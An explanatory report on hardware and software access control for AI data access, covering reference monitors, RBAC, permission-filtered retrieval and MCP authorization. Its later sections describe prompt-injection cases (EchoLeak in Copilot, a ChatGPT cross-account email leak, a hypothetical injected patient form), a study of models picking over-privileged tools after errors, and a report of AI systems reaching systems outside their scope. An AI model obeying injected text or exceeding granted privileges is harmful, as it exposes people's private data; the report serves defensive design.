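# Hardware-Enforced Access Control and Software Permission Systems for AI Data Access

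## What it means to control access to data, and what counts as hardware enforcement

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which people and programs may do what with which data, and enforces those decisions. Operating systems control access to files, and databases control access to records. AI systems are a new kind of client for these controls. A language model that answers questions about an organisation's documents has to read documents, so someone must decide which ones it may read, on whose behalf, and how to stop it from reading the rest.

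In a software permission system, a program blocks unauthorized access. This program may be an operating system, a database, or the framework that runs an AI agent. In hardware-enforced access control, which some writers call physical or substrate-level gating, the final barrier is a circuit, a key inside a chip, or the absence of a connection. Advocates argue that hardware enforcement is harder to bypass. Judging that argument requires some vocabulary, most of which dates from the shared mainframes of the 1970s and is still useful.

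### Subjects, objects and the policy between them

A subject is whatever requests access, such as a person, a running program or an AI agent. An object is what the subject wants to access, such as a file, a record, a device or another program. An operation is what the subject wants to do with the object, such as read, write or execute it. The policy specifies which combinations of the three are allowed, and the enforcement mechanism ensures that actual requests comply. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, strictly separates the specification of access from the mechanism that enforces it. This separation is useful because a sound mechanism will faithfully enforce a bad policy. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in guidance for US federal agencies, explain that an access decision can depend on attributes of the subject, the object and the operation, and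 sometimes on conditions in the environment.

Take a hospital that gives its nurses an AI assistant. A nurse types a question, say when a patient last had a painkiller, and the assistant looks through the notes and answers. The assistant may read the notes of that nurse's own patients. It may not read other patients' notes, and it may not read the billing store, where the hospital keeps payment records. If a nurse's patients are simply the people on her ward, the policy fits into a small grid of the kind known as an access matrix:

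| Subject | Notes, ward A | Notes, ward B | Billing store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, working for a ward A nurse | read | none | none |
| Assistant, working for a ward B nurse | none | read | none |
| Billing clerk | none | none | read, update |

The same program appears in the first two rows, possibly on the same machine, but it is working for a different person in each. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on protection architectures, use the word "principal" for the entity that receives authorizations, which makes it the unit of accountability in the system. If the hospital gives the assistant one account that can read every ward's notes, it merges the two rows into one principal. A checker further down that sees only the account name can't tell which person the assistant is working for, however well it is built.

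### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. The usual practice was to clear every user for the most secret item in the machine and put the defences around the outside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for doing without that uniform clearance. The panel wanted to protect against what it called a malicious user, who gets past the outer defences with a legitimate account and then writes programs to get at everything else.

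The panel's answer was the reference monitor, an idealised checker that compares every reference a program makes, whether to data, to another program or to a device, with a list of what the user behind the program may do. A real implementation has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must run on every access, without exception.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

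The first requirement is necessary because the checker's verdicts are worthless if a user can alter it. The third is there because testing alone proves little. Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system, because a team that fails has shown only that this team failed, though no known team had yet done so. Confidence has to come from examining the whole mechanism, which is impossible if the mechanism is enormous.

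Anderson checked one commercial system of the day against the list, a Honeywell 635 running the operating system GCOS III. Its bounds register, a circuit that confined each user's program to its own region of memory, resembled a reference monitor but did not check every access. To read from a disk, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran in a privileged state with bounds checking switched off. Even if the operating system is counted as the checker, it and its supporting software were 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too large for anyone to analyse completely. The system was also open to tampering, as several successful penetration exercises had already shown.

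*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) found the same pattern on most machines of the period, not only Honeywell's. The hardware confined user programs well enough, but the operating system ran unconfined because it needed to reach all of memory to do its job. Every part of the operating system therefore had to be correct for the protection to hold. On most of these systems, a service routine inside the operating system could not determine which program had called it, so it had no good way to check whether the request was proper.

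The concept also assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that nobody interferes with the communication lines, and that the hardware works. Anderson was not very worried about hardware faults, because experience with large shared systems suggested that they had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents. That may have been a fair reading of the evidence in 1972, but security depends much more on working hardware when the hardware is supposed to be the barrier.

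### The trusted computing base

The second requirement allows some programs to be exempt from the checks, but in Anderson's scheme those programs then become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Everything the policy depends on in this way is the trusted computing base. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines it as all of a system's protection mechanisms, across hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce the policy. A component belongs to the base if its failure can break the policy, whether or not it deserves trust.

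For the hospital assistant, the trusted computing base includes the processor, the operating system, the database that holds the notes and the program that fetches them. It also includes the login system and the staff directory that records who works on which ward, because a wrong entry in that directory can disclose a patient's notes, just as a faulty chip can.

Whether the language model belongs to the trusted computing base depends on the design. Suppose the fetching program can retrieve every note in the hospital, and the only safeguard is a written instruction to the model to discuss only the nurse's own patients. The model is then the final check, and a poor one, because other text in its input can change how it behaves and nobody can completely analyse a network with billions of parameters. If the fetching program instead blocks ward B's notes during a ward A nurse's session, the model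 cannot disclose them by that route however it behaves, so it is outside the trusted computing base, at least for those notes.

Shrinking the base in this way is an old idea. Anderson proposed gathering the security functions into a "kernel" that held the record of who may do what, the programs that maintain that record, and the functions that turn it into tables the hardware can check. The kernel would be considerably smaller than a whole operating system, so there was some hope of showing that it was correct.

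Anderson considered a problem similar to the hospital's in 1972. He thought a secure query system was feasible even on the flawed machines of the time, provided that users could do nothing except query and that the checker sat inside the query system and examined every reference to the database. The builders would still need clearances, because a hidden entrance left by one of the programmers would defeat the system. A nurse with a chat window seems to be this kind of restricted user, but the assistant between her and the database may not be, because many AI agents can write and run their own programs, which the restriction was meant to prevent.

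### Four ways an AI system reaches data

"Every access" is a demanding phrase for an AI system, because data can reach it by at least four paths.

The earliest is the training set, the text a developer uses to adjust the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. If the hospital trains its assistant on last year's notes, the last chance to check access comes when somebody assembles those notes. No nurse has asked the assistant anything at that point, so a checker has no nurse's permissions to look up.

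In retrieval-augmented generation, the data arrives later, when a search program fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A check at this stage can depend on who is asking, so this is the natural place for a rule like the hospital's.

Tools are the third path. The model requests an action, such as opening a medication chart or calling the appointments service, and a surrounding program carries it out under some account. It is not settled which account the program should use or whose authority it should act under. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST (2026) asks industry how AI agents differ from other software agents and what challenges they create for identity and authorization. On the accompanying page, which invited comments until 2 April 2026, NIST (2026) also asks about auditing agents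 and about controls against prompt injection, meaning text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction although the text's author has no right to instruct it.

The fourth path is stored state, which consists of the model's weights, saved conversations, search indexes, and caches that keep partly processed input to avoid recomputing it. When a patient moves from ward A to ward B, the hospital updates the permissions on her notes, but a cached copy from yesterday's session is a separate object. Unless that copy has its own permissions and someone keeps them current, the ward A nurse's assistant can still use it. Checking permissions at retrieval doesn't prevent this, because the assistant reads the cached copy without retrieving the notes again.

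### A test for hardware enforcement

Nearly every access check involves both software and circuits, so the presence of a chip doesn't show that hardware enforces the check. A better test is whether software running on the machine can change or skip the final check. If it can, the barrier is a software permission system, even if it is marketed as something else. Three examples show that this test rarely gives a plain yes or no.

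A page table is a list, held in memory, of the blocks of physical memory, called pages, that a program may use and what it may do with them. A circuit in the processor checks the program's memory accesses against the list. An ordinary program can't edit the list or avoid the circuit, so for such a program this counts as hardware enforcement. But the core of the operating system writes the list, so anyone who controls that core can give any program access to any page, and the circuit will enforce the changed list.

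A processor with a trusted execution environment goes further by encrypting the memory of a protected area under a key that stays inside the chip, so the host's operating system can read only scrambled data there. Software inside the area can still read everything unencrypted, so it matters which software that is. An outsider can find out through attestation, a signed statement from the chip. The protection also depends on the chip's own firmware, which is software too. The answer to the test is therefore "no" for the host's operating system and "yes" for a short list of programs.

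If a network cable is the only link between the assistant's machine and the billing store, and a technician removes it, no program on the machine can restore the connection. The two machines are then close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, in which no information or control can flow between compartments. This holds only while there is no other route, such as a forgotten wireless adapter. The method is also crude, because it enforces the billing column of the hospital's matrix but cannot separate ward A's notes from ward B's if both are in the same database.

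The test must also specify which software, because the operating system beneath an AI's program may easily tamper with a check that the program itself cannot. The data that the circuit relies on matters as much as the circuit. Anderson favoured computers in which each piece of code or data had a descriptor, a small record of what a program may do with it, and the hardware interpreted these descriptors. But he passed over one such machine, the Burroughs 6700, because it left some descriptors where user programs could access them. He also denied that descriptor machines were intrinsically secure. He wanted hardware mainly for efficiency. A software interpreter might be adequate for a query system, but it would be too slow if it had to check every memory reference of an arbitrary program. The claim that hardware is harder to bypass needs separate support.

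### Four attackers

How hard a control is to bypass also depends on the attacker. A system like the hospital's has four possible attackers, who differ in what they can access.

The first only supplies text to the AI. This could be a patient who types something into an online form that ends up in the notes, or the author of a web page the assistant reads. The second is code running under the AI's account, such as a malicious software package or a program the assistant wrote itself. This most closely resembles the malicious user of 1972. The third is the administrator of the host, at the hospital or at a cloud company, who controls the operating system. The fourth has physical access and can open the case, move cables or attach instruments. The 1972 scheme mostly relies on guards to stop this person, although Anderson noted that a checker someone can alter by hand is no more trustworthy than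 one a program can alter.

The table applies the test to each of them. It gives the answers that the designs intend, leaving aside flaws in particular products.

| Can the attacker change or skip the final check? | Supplies text | Code under the AI's account | Host administrator | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check inside the agent framework | not directly | often, if both share an account | yes | yes |
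| Page table | no | no | yes | yes |
| Trusted execution environment | no | no, though code inside the area sees its data | no | depends on the design |
| Cut cable | no | no | no | yes, by reconnecting it |

The barriers lower in the table hold against more powerful attackers, and the administrator's column changes most. The column for the attacker who supplies text hardly changes, and its entries make the barriers look safer against this attacker than they are. Anderson observed that confining users to a query system reduces the threat without removing it, since they can still probe for flaws with nonsensical commands and false parameters. With a language model, the attacker may not need a flaw in the checker. If the assistant already has permission to read a note, the attacker's text could persuade it to repeat the note to the wrong person without defeating any check in the table.

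## How software permission systems decide what an AI may read

An assistant that has permission to read a note can repeat it to the wrong person. That permission usually comes from somebody's job. Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as "ward A nurse", and gives the roles to people. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, describes RBAC as typical of systems that fetch documents for a language model.

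### Roles, sessions and the rule

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) set RBAC against discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who else may read it. They argued that discretionary control was the wrong main defence for many companies and civilian agencies. A hospital is an easy case, since the nurse who writes a note has no business deciding who else in the building can see it. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave a formal definition. Their basic model has four sets: users $U$, roles $R$, permissions $P$ and sessions $S$. A permission is approval for some operation on one or more objects, such as reading ward A's notes. Two relations connect the sets:

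- $UA \subseteq U \times R$ records which users hold which roles.
- $PA \subseteq P \times R$ records which permissions belong to which roles.

A session is a stretch of work by one user, who switches on some or all of her roles for it. Write $user(s)$ for the user behind session $s$ and $roles(s)$ for the active roles. She can switch on only roles that she holds:

$$roles(s) \subseteq \{\, r \mid (user(s), r) \in UA \,\}$$

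The system lets session $s$ use permission $p$ if and only if at least one active role carries it:

$$\exists\, r \in roles(s) \ \text{such that}\ (p, r) \in PA$$

Suppose a ward A nurse covers the billing desk on Fridays and so holds two roles. While only her nurse role is active, requests to the billing store fail. Until she switches on the billing role, a mistake or a bad program in her session can't reach payment records. An AI assistant weakens this protection if the program that opens the session switches on every role she holds, because even a question about painkillers then runs with access to the billing store.

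Roles save work because people change jobs more often than the jobs themselves change. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations in which a role's permissions changed more slowly than its membership. When a nurse changes wards, the administrator edits one entry in the user assignments $UA$ and leaves the permission assignments $PA$ alone. According to NIST, a consolidated version of the model appeared in 2000 and became a US industry standard, INCITS 359, in 2004.

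Sandhu and colleagues acknowledged what the model leaves out. It can't stop an administrator from attaching far too many permissions to a role, and it doesn't control sequences of operations. If an assistant reads a note and then sends an email, RBAC checks each step separately, even if only the combination is harmful. The "user" in the paper is a human being. They noted that the concept could be extended to robots and other autonomous agents, but left those out for simplicity.

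### Attributes and relationships

The hospital may want a finer rule, such as letting a nurse read notes only from her own ward and only during her shift. With roles alone, it would need a separate role for each combination of ward and shift. Course notes from Rutgers University call the result "role explosion", hundreds of narrow roles that nobody can keep track of.

Attribute-based access control replaces the list of roles with conditions on the user, the object and the circumstances. The hospital's rule now lets a nurse read a note if the note belongs to her ward and the current time falls within her shift. RBAC is the special case in which the only attribute is the role. With many attributes, however, an administrator may struggle to work out who can read a given note today.

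In relationship-based control, as RAND's *Access Controls* defines it, the decision depends on how a specific identity relates to a specific resource. For example, a nurse may read a note about a patient because she cares for that patient. When the patient moves to ward B and another nurse takes over her care, the permission passes to that nurse. RAND also repeats advice from the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes guidance for developers, to prefer attributes or relationships over roles where appropriate, deny access by default, and check permissions on every request.

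### One question, from login to answer

A ward A nurse asks the assistant when a patient last had a painkiller. In a typical design, the following happens:

1. **Login.** The hospital's identity system confirms who she is and looks up her roles.
2. **Token.** The identity system issues a token, a short signed record that names her, lists what she may do and says when it expires. The assistant's program attaches the token to requests it makes for her.
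3. **Query.** The program converts her question into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The document index holds a vector for each passage of the notes and looks for the $k$ nearest to the question, perhaps ten.
4. **Permission filter.** A checker takes her identity from the token, never from the wording of the question, and removes every passage she may not read.
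5. **Model input.** The program places the remaining passages next to the question.
6. **Answer.** The model writes a reply, and the program shows it to her.

The filter in step 4 needs the set of documents the nurse may read. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, a system for applying RBAC to vector search, write that set as a union over the user's roles:

$$acc(u) = \bigcup_{r \,:\, (u,r) \in UA} \{\, d \mid r \text{ may read } d \,\}$$

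This set stops helping after step 5. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* notes that permission rules can hardly constrain what the model generates once it has the text, and describes newer designs that check permissions again just before the text reaches the model.

Step 6 assumes that only the nurse sees the answer. If she asks in a group chat, a porter may read it as well. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that the system use only documents that every active participant may read, which replaces the set for one user with the intersection $\bigcap_u acc(u)$. The same condition would apply to any documents used to fine-tune the model. This rule is safe but makes the assistant less useful, because adding one porter to the chat can exclude almost all the documents it could otherwise use.

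### Filtering before or after the search

Steps 3 and 4 can happen in either order. The simplest system searches all of the hospital's notes and then discards the ones the nurse isn't allowed to read. This approach can fail in two ways.

One failure is that she gets too little. Suppose she may read one note in twenty, and readable notes turn up among the matches at that same rate. Of the ten nearest passages, the filter will on average leave her half a passage, and about 60% of the time it will leave nothing, although the answer is in a note she may read. The measure of this loss is recall, the share of the best permitted matches that the search returns. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, point out that a missed record can change a treatment decision. They define an inflation factor

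$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{\text{vectors in the index}}{\text{vectors in the index that the role may read}} \right\rceil$$

and estimate that the search must look for $\lambda k$ matches to keep its recall. For this nurse $\lambda$ is 20, so a search for ten passages becomes a search for 200.

The other failure is a leak. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval-augmented generation, cites a study by Namboothiri (2026) in which fetching passages before checking permissions exposed unauthorized ones in 86.1% of base queries. The user may not have seen those passages, but once a forbidden passage leaves the database, any program that handles it before the filter, including one that writes logs, could leak it. The survey also cites two 2026 studies in which enforcing permissions inside the database engine eliminated leakage between customers who shared a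 system.

The survey and *HoneyBee* can both be right about row-level security, a database feature that hides individual rows from users who lack permission, though they seem to disagree. The survey lists it among the cures for leakage, while *HoneyBee* uses the version in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, as its example of filtering after the search. Row-level security can discard forbidden rows after the similarity search but before anything leaves the database. This closes the obvious leak because the assistant's program never receives those rows, but the search still processes notes the nurse can't read, which reduces recall or speed. Some leakage may also remain, since the database has processed the forbidden text. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) presents an attack on systems that filter in this order.

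The opposite extreme is a separate index for each role, holding only what that role may read. Every match is then permitted, so no filtering is needed. This takes more storage, because a note that five roles share has to be stored five times. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Using one index per user or per combination of roles multiplied storage more than 50 times but less than doubled the speed.

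Most recent approaches fall somewhere in between. *HoneyBee* copies selected documents into overlapping partitions and answers queries up to six times faster than row-level security, with 1.4 times the storage. Han and colleagues split the data into blocks by the exact set of roles that may read each vector, then copy or merge blocks within a storage budget. On three datasets with single-role queries, their main method ran 8.69 to 42.61 times faster than *HoneyBee*. Each group measured its own system, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. Han and colleagues also found that one shared index with a filter is more efficient for someone who may read most of the data. This suggests that a hospital might reasonably handle queries from a ward nurse and a medical director differently.

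Some products add a second filter, a model that guesses from a passage's meaning whether it is confidential. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that one such filter's recall, the share of confidential material it catches, fell to 74.35% when queries left out explicit project names. A permission lookup doesn't depend on how a query is phrased, but it does need correct labels. The survey cites hybrid defences for graph-based retrieval that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were randomly wrong.

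### Whose identity the agent carries

If the assistant also calls other services, such as the pharmacy's ordering system, it must present an identity to each of them. Using one account for everybody would again hide whose request it is. If the assistant instead logs in as the nurse, the pharmacy can't tell that a program is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate users this way, and recommends delegation, in which the token names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. The pharmacy's log can then show that the assistant placed an order on the nurse's behalf.

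*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes three linked records. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two records, sets limits, and includes conditions such as an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked the token.

An agent may in turn hand part of the job to another agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires an unbroken chain of delegation that begins with a user who may access the resource. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that each link should narrow the permitted actions and never widen them. If $A_1$ is what the first agent may do for user $u$, $A_2$ what its helper may do, and so on, then

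$$A_n \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_2 \subseteq A_1 \subseteq perm(u)$$

where $perm(u)$ is everything the user may do herself. *AI Identity* describes this as difficult to enforce in production.

Most current designs build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to use her data at some service without giving it her password. The program receives an access token with one or more scopes, which are named kinds of permission such as "read files". The token is typically a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it, including a thief. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that a scope covers a type of operation when the user had one particular operation in mind. If she tells an agent to pay $100 and the token allows payments up to $500, the service will accept a payment of $499. Similarly, if a nurse asks an agent about one patient, a scope for reading notes would open every note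 she may read. *AI Identity* objects that OAuth presumes a person who is present to give consent and a single step of delegation, whereas agents often act long after the user has left.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The program on the agent's side is the client, and the program that offers the tool is the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 revision, describes how a client gets permission over a network. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it, ideally naming the required scope. The client then directs the user's browser to an authorization server. If the user agrees, the client receives an access token, which it must include in every later request.

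The client must specify which MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. The companion page, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token rather than pass on the client's. If someone malicious gains control of the hospital's appointments tool, they therefore shouldn't be able to use the nurse's token at the notes server.

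The companion page recommends short-lived access tokens, so that a leaked one soon stops working. For longer jobs, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user each time. Refresh tokens let jobs run overnight, but they also let the client keep its access when the user is no longer monitoring it.

When a task needs a scope that the client's token lacks, the server can refuse the request and name the missing scope. The client should then request that scope along with all the scopes it requested earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, says this approach suits long tasks that need additional privileges as new information appears. It spares the user repeated approvals, but an agent's authority tends to grow over a session, because a scope it needed briefly in the morning is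 still in the token it requests in the afternoon.

MCP's authorization rules have gaps. Authorization is optional, so a server can comply with the protocol without checking whether a request is authorized. The rules don't cover servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output, which use whatever credentials are in their environment. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an extension for enterprises that puts the organisation's identity provider in control of who may reach which MCP server, so the hospital can set policy in one place. Existing controls also don't specify what should happen when a permitted call returns something new, such as a link to a shared folder. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes a further check before the agent can use the new resource.

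### Why stable roles fit agents badly

A role works when an administrator can predict what a job requires. A general-purpose agent has no fixed job, because its needs depend on the request and can change halfway through. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A common type of broad token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A token restricted to that repository would be safer, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

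*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the levels at which someone has to set limits on an agent: which tools it can see, whether the current step requires the tool it picked, what arguments it passes, how much of the output goes back to the model, and what it may delegate. A role in role-based access control (RBAC) usually determines which tools the agent can see but does not specify much of the rest.

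In practice, administrators and users grant too many permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities in cloud systems used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents. They also cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless, but a check that people nearly always approve is unlikely to stop much.

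*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable models limit themselves to low-privilege tools when those are enough for the task. It used 544 simulated scenarios across eight fields, including healthcare. Each scenario gave the agent a task, three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and then human reviewers, checked that every tool could do the job alone, so no agent needed a high-privilege tool. GPT-5.2 was also one of the eleven models tested. The researchers made calls to the low-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, and gave each agent up to five turns. An agent counted as over-privileged if it used any high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

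Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The table shows two rates for five of them: one for healthcare scenarios, and one for scenarios from all fields in which the powerful tool exposed more data than the task needed.

| Model | Healthcare scenarios | Excess data exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 33.8% | 38.4% |
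| GPT-5.2 | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The two weakest results come from small models, and newer models may well do better than all of these. The pattern behind the averages is more worrying, because GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The test is strict, since a person who hit two connection errors might also use the administrator's tool. But temporary errors are common on a hospital network, and a model that is careful only while everything works can't replace a limit in the permission system. Prompt instructions helped somewhat but gave limited protection once tools began to fail. Additional training reduced the problem substantially.

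*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) asks whether a label on each tool would help, and notes that MCP already lets servers attach hints about a tool's effects, though its authors found no evaluation of whether agents use them. Parkinson and colleagues would go further and charge for privilege. In their proposal, an agent starts with little authority and spends from a budget to borrow more for a limited time. The price rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel to the outside all at once. If $\phi$ is the share of the combination the session already has, the price multiplier is

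$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

An assistant that has read a patient's online form has one of the three elements, and the system charges it 1.5 times the base price. Once the assistant also reads the clinical notes, the system charges it three times the base price and refuses any request for outside email. No experiment has tested this design, and an administrator chooses the prices rather than basing them on measured risk.

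When an agent's temporary access to the notes ends, the text it has read is still in the model's input. Roles and expiring tokens don't address this, so Parkinson and colleagues propose keeping "sensitive data" on the session's record until someone discards the whole context.

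## How software permission layers are bypassed

Giving an assistant more permission than its task needs is one way a software permission system can let data reach the wrong person. Most known cases fall into six kinds of failure, and the table shows how each might look in the hospital.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check | One path to the data has no check on it | The notes server checks permissions, but the backup folder doesn't |
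| Stolen identity | The check works, but somebody presents another person's credentials | A thief uses a nurse's token from home |
| Excessive grant | The policy permits more than the job requires | The assistant's account can read every ward's notes |
| Confused deputy | A program uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority | Text in a patient's online form gets the assistant to send out another patient's notes |
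| Fault beneath the check | A lower layer breaks, so the check above it no longer protects anything | A bug in the operating system lets any program edit the permission table |
| Changed rules | An administrator alters the policy or the checker | A technician gives himself the medical director's role |

Real incidents often combine several of these.

### Missing checks and stolen identities

A reference monitor has to check every access, and in a large system it is easy to overlook one. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 9 September 2026) describes an example that Check Point Research found in ChatGPT. When ChatGPT runs code for a user, it does so in a container, an isolated workspace that can't communicate directly with other accounts' containers. However, all containers could reach an internal store that OpenAI used to supply software for them to install.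 According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a container could attach notes to an item in the store, and a container from any other account could read them. This indirect route between accounts had no check.

In Check Point's demonstration, the victim started from a prompt or shared conversation that the attacker had supplied. During one ordinary reply, ChatGPT passed email from the victim's Gmail account to the attacker's session. A missing check let the data cross between accounts. ChatGPT fetched the email because of a separate confused-deputy failure, in which it used the victim's access to carry out the attacker's instructions. OpenAI has since closed the path.

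When an intruder uses stolen credentials, the permission checks work correctly, but they apply the permissions of the credentials' owner. In August 2025, intruders used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites, to export those companies' customer records from Salesforce. The tokens were genuine, so they gave the intruders the same access as Drift. Google's threat analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

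AI agents make a stolen identity more valuable. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust says in The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) that a thief can now use the victim's privileges and AI agents as well as the stolen information. Some bypasses happen without a thief. OpenAI, Google and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their AI systems had reached systems outside their permitted scope.

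### Faults beneath the check and changes to the rules

A permission check in a database or agent framework is software that relies on the operating system to protect its memory and files. In October 2016, Linux developers fixed a flaw called Dirty COW that had been in the kernel, the core of the operating system, since 2007. A timing error in the kernel's memory management let ordinary users write to files they had permission only to read, even though the file permissions were set correctly. The write should have gone to a private copy of the file but could reach the original. The flaw affected most Linux systems of the period, including Android phones, and let someone who could run a program on one take full control of it. Flaws in memory chips can also undermine a correct check. In a Rowhammer attack, repeated access to some rows of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows.

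Administrators can bypass a check without exploiting a flaw, because somebody must be able to edit permissions and logging rules. According to US prosecutors, a developer with administrator rights at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti copied gigabytes of confidential company data in December 2020. He set some logs to expire after one day, which helped hide the copying, then posed as an outside hacker and demanded nearly $2 million. He pleaded guilty in 2023.

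The hospital could require a second administrator to approve such changes. That would stop a dishonest technician acting alone, but the approval rule is also a setting, and someone who controls the machine that runs the software can change it.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of this failure. It describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

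Tymshare's customers shared a compiler and could name a file to receive its optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

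A user learned the name of Tymshare's billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler's licence allowed it to. The operating system therefore let the compiler write debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Each component had worked as designed, and Hardy could not find a good place to fix the problem. The compiler could block writes outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block debugging output to SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access might want to put it there. It could block the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and programmers would have to update the compiler whenever the staff added another. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence, and they could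 have discovered the problem only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler served two masters and could not keep their authority apart. Let $I$ be the set of files that the user may write and $L$ the set that the licence covers. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to a file $f$ if

$$f \in I \cup L$$

The right test was $f \in I$ for debugging output and $f \in L$ for statistics. BILL was in $L$ but not in $I$, so it passed the combined test but would have failed the one for debugging output.

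The licence was also too broad, since the compiler needed one file and was given access to a whole directory. With permission for STAT alone, the compiler could not have touched the billing records, but a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics, as Hardy notes. A narrower licence reduces the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still be tricked into misusing the permission it has.

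Tymshare tried adding a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the company also had authority mechanisms for things other than files. The rule for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and the operations the holder may perform on it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would hand over a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for writing to it, and so could not hand one over. Each write would use one specific capability, so the compiler could not confuse its own authority with the user's.

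Hardy was not neutral, since he worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities, but the distinction is real. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems are fundamentally different from object capabilities, the form of capabilities used in programming languages. They also gave the first formal definition, in a programming-language setting, of what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks.

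Capabilities work well against an outsider who supplies a name. They help less when the program decides what to do next by reading the outsider's text, as a language model often does, because the program may then choose the wrong capability from those it holds.

### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

Suppose a patient enters a sentence in the hospital's online form telling the nurse's AI assistant to include another patient's notes in its reply. The assistant reads the form because it is part of the record. If it treats the sentence as an instruction, it uses the nurse's permissions for the patient who wrote it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it repeats the accident at Tymshare with the assistant in place of the compiler.

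In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found such a flaw, later called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the case. Copilot could read an employee's email and any files the employee could open. The attacker needed no account or access to Copilot and only had to email the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email alongside internal documents and follow the instructions in it. Confidential details in the reply then left the company without the employee clicking on anything, because the software that displayed the reply automatically contacted an outside address.

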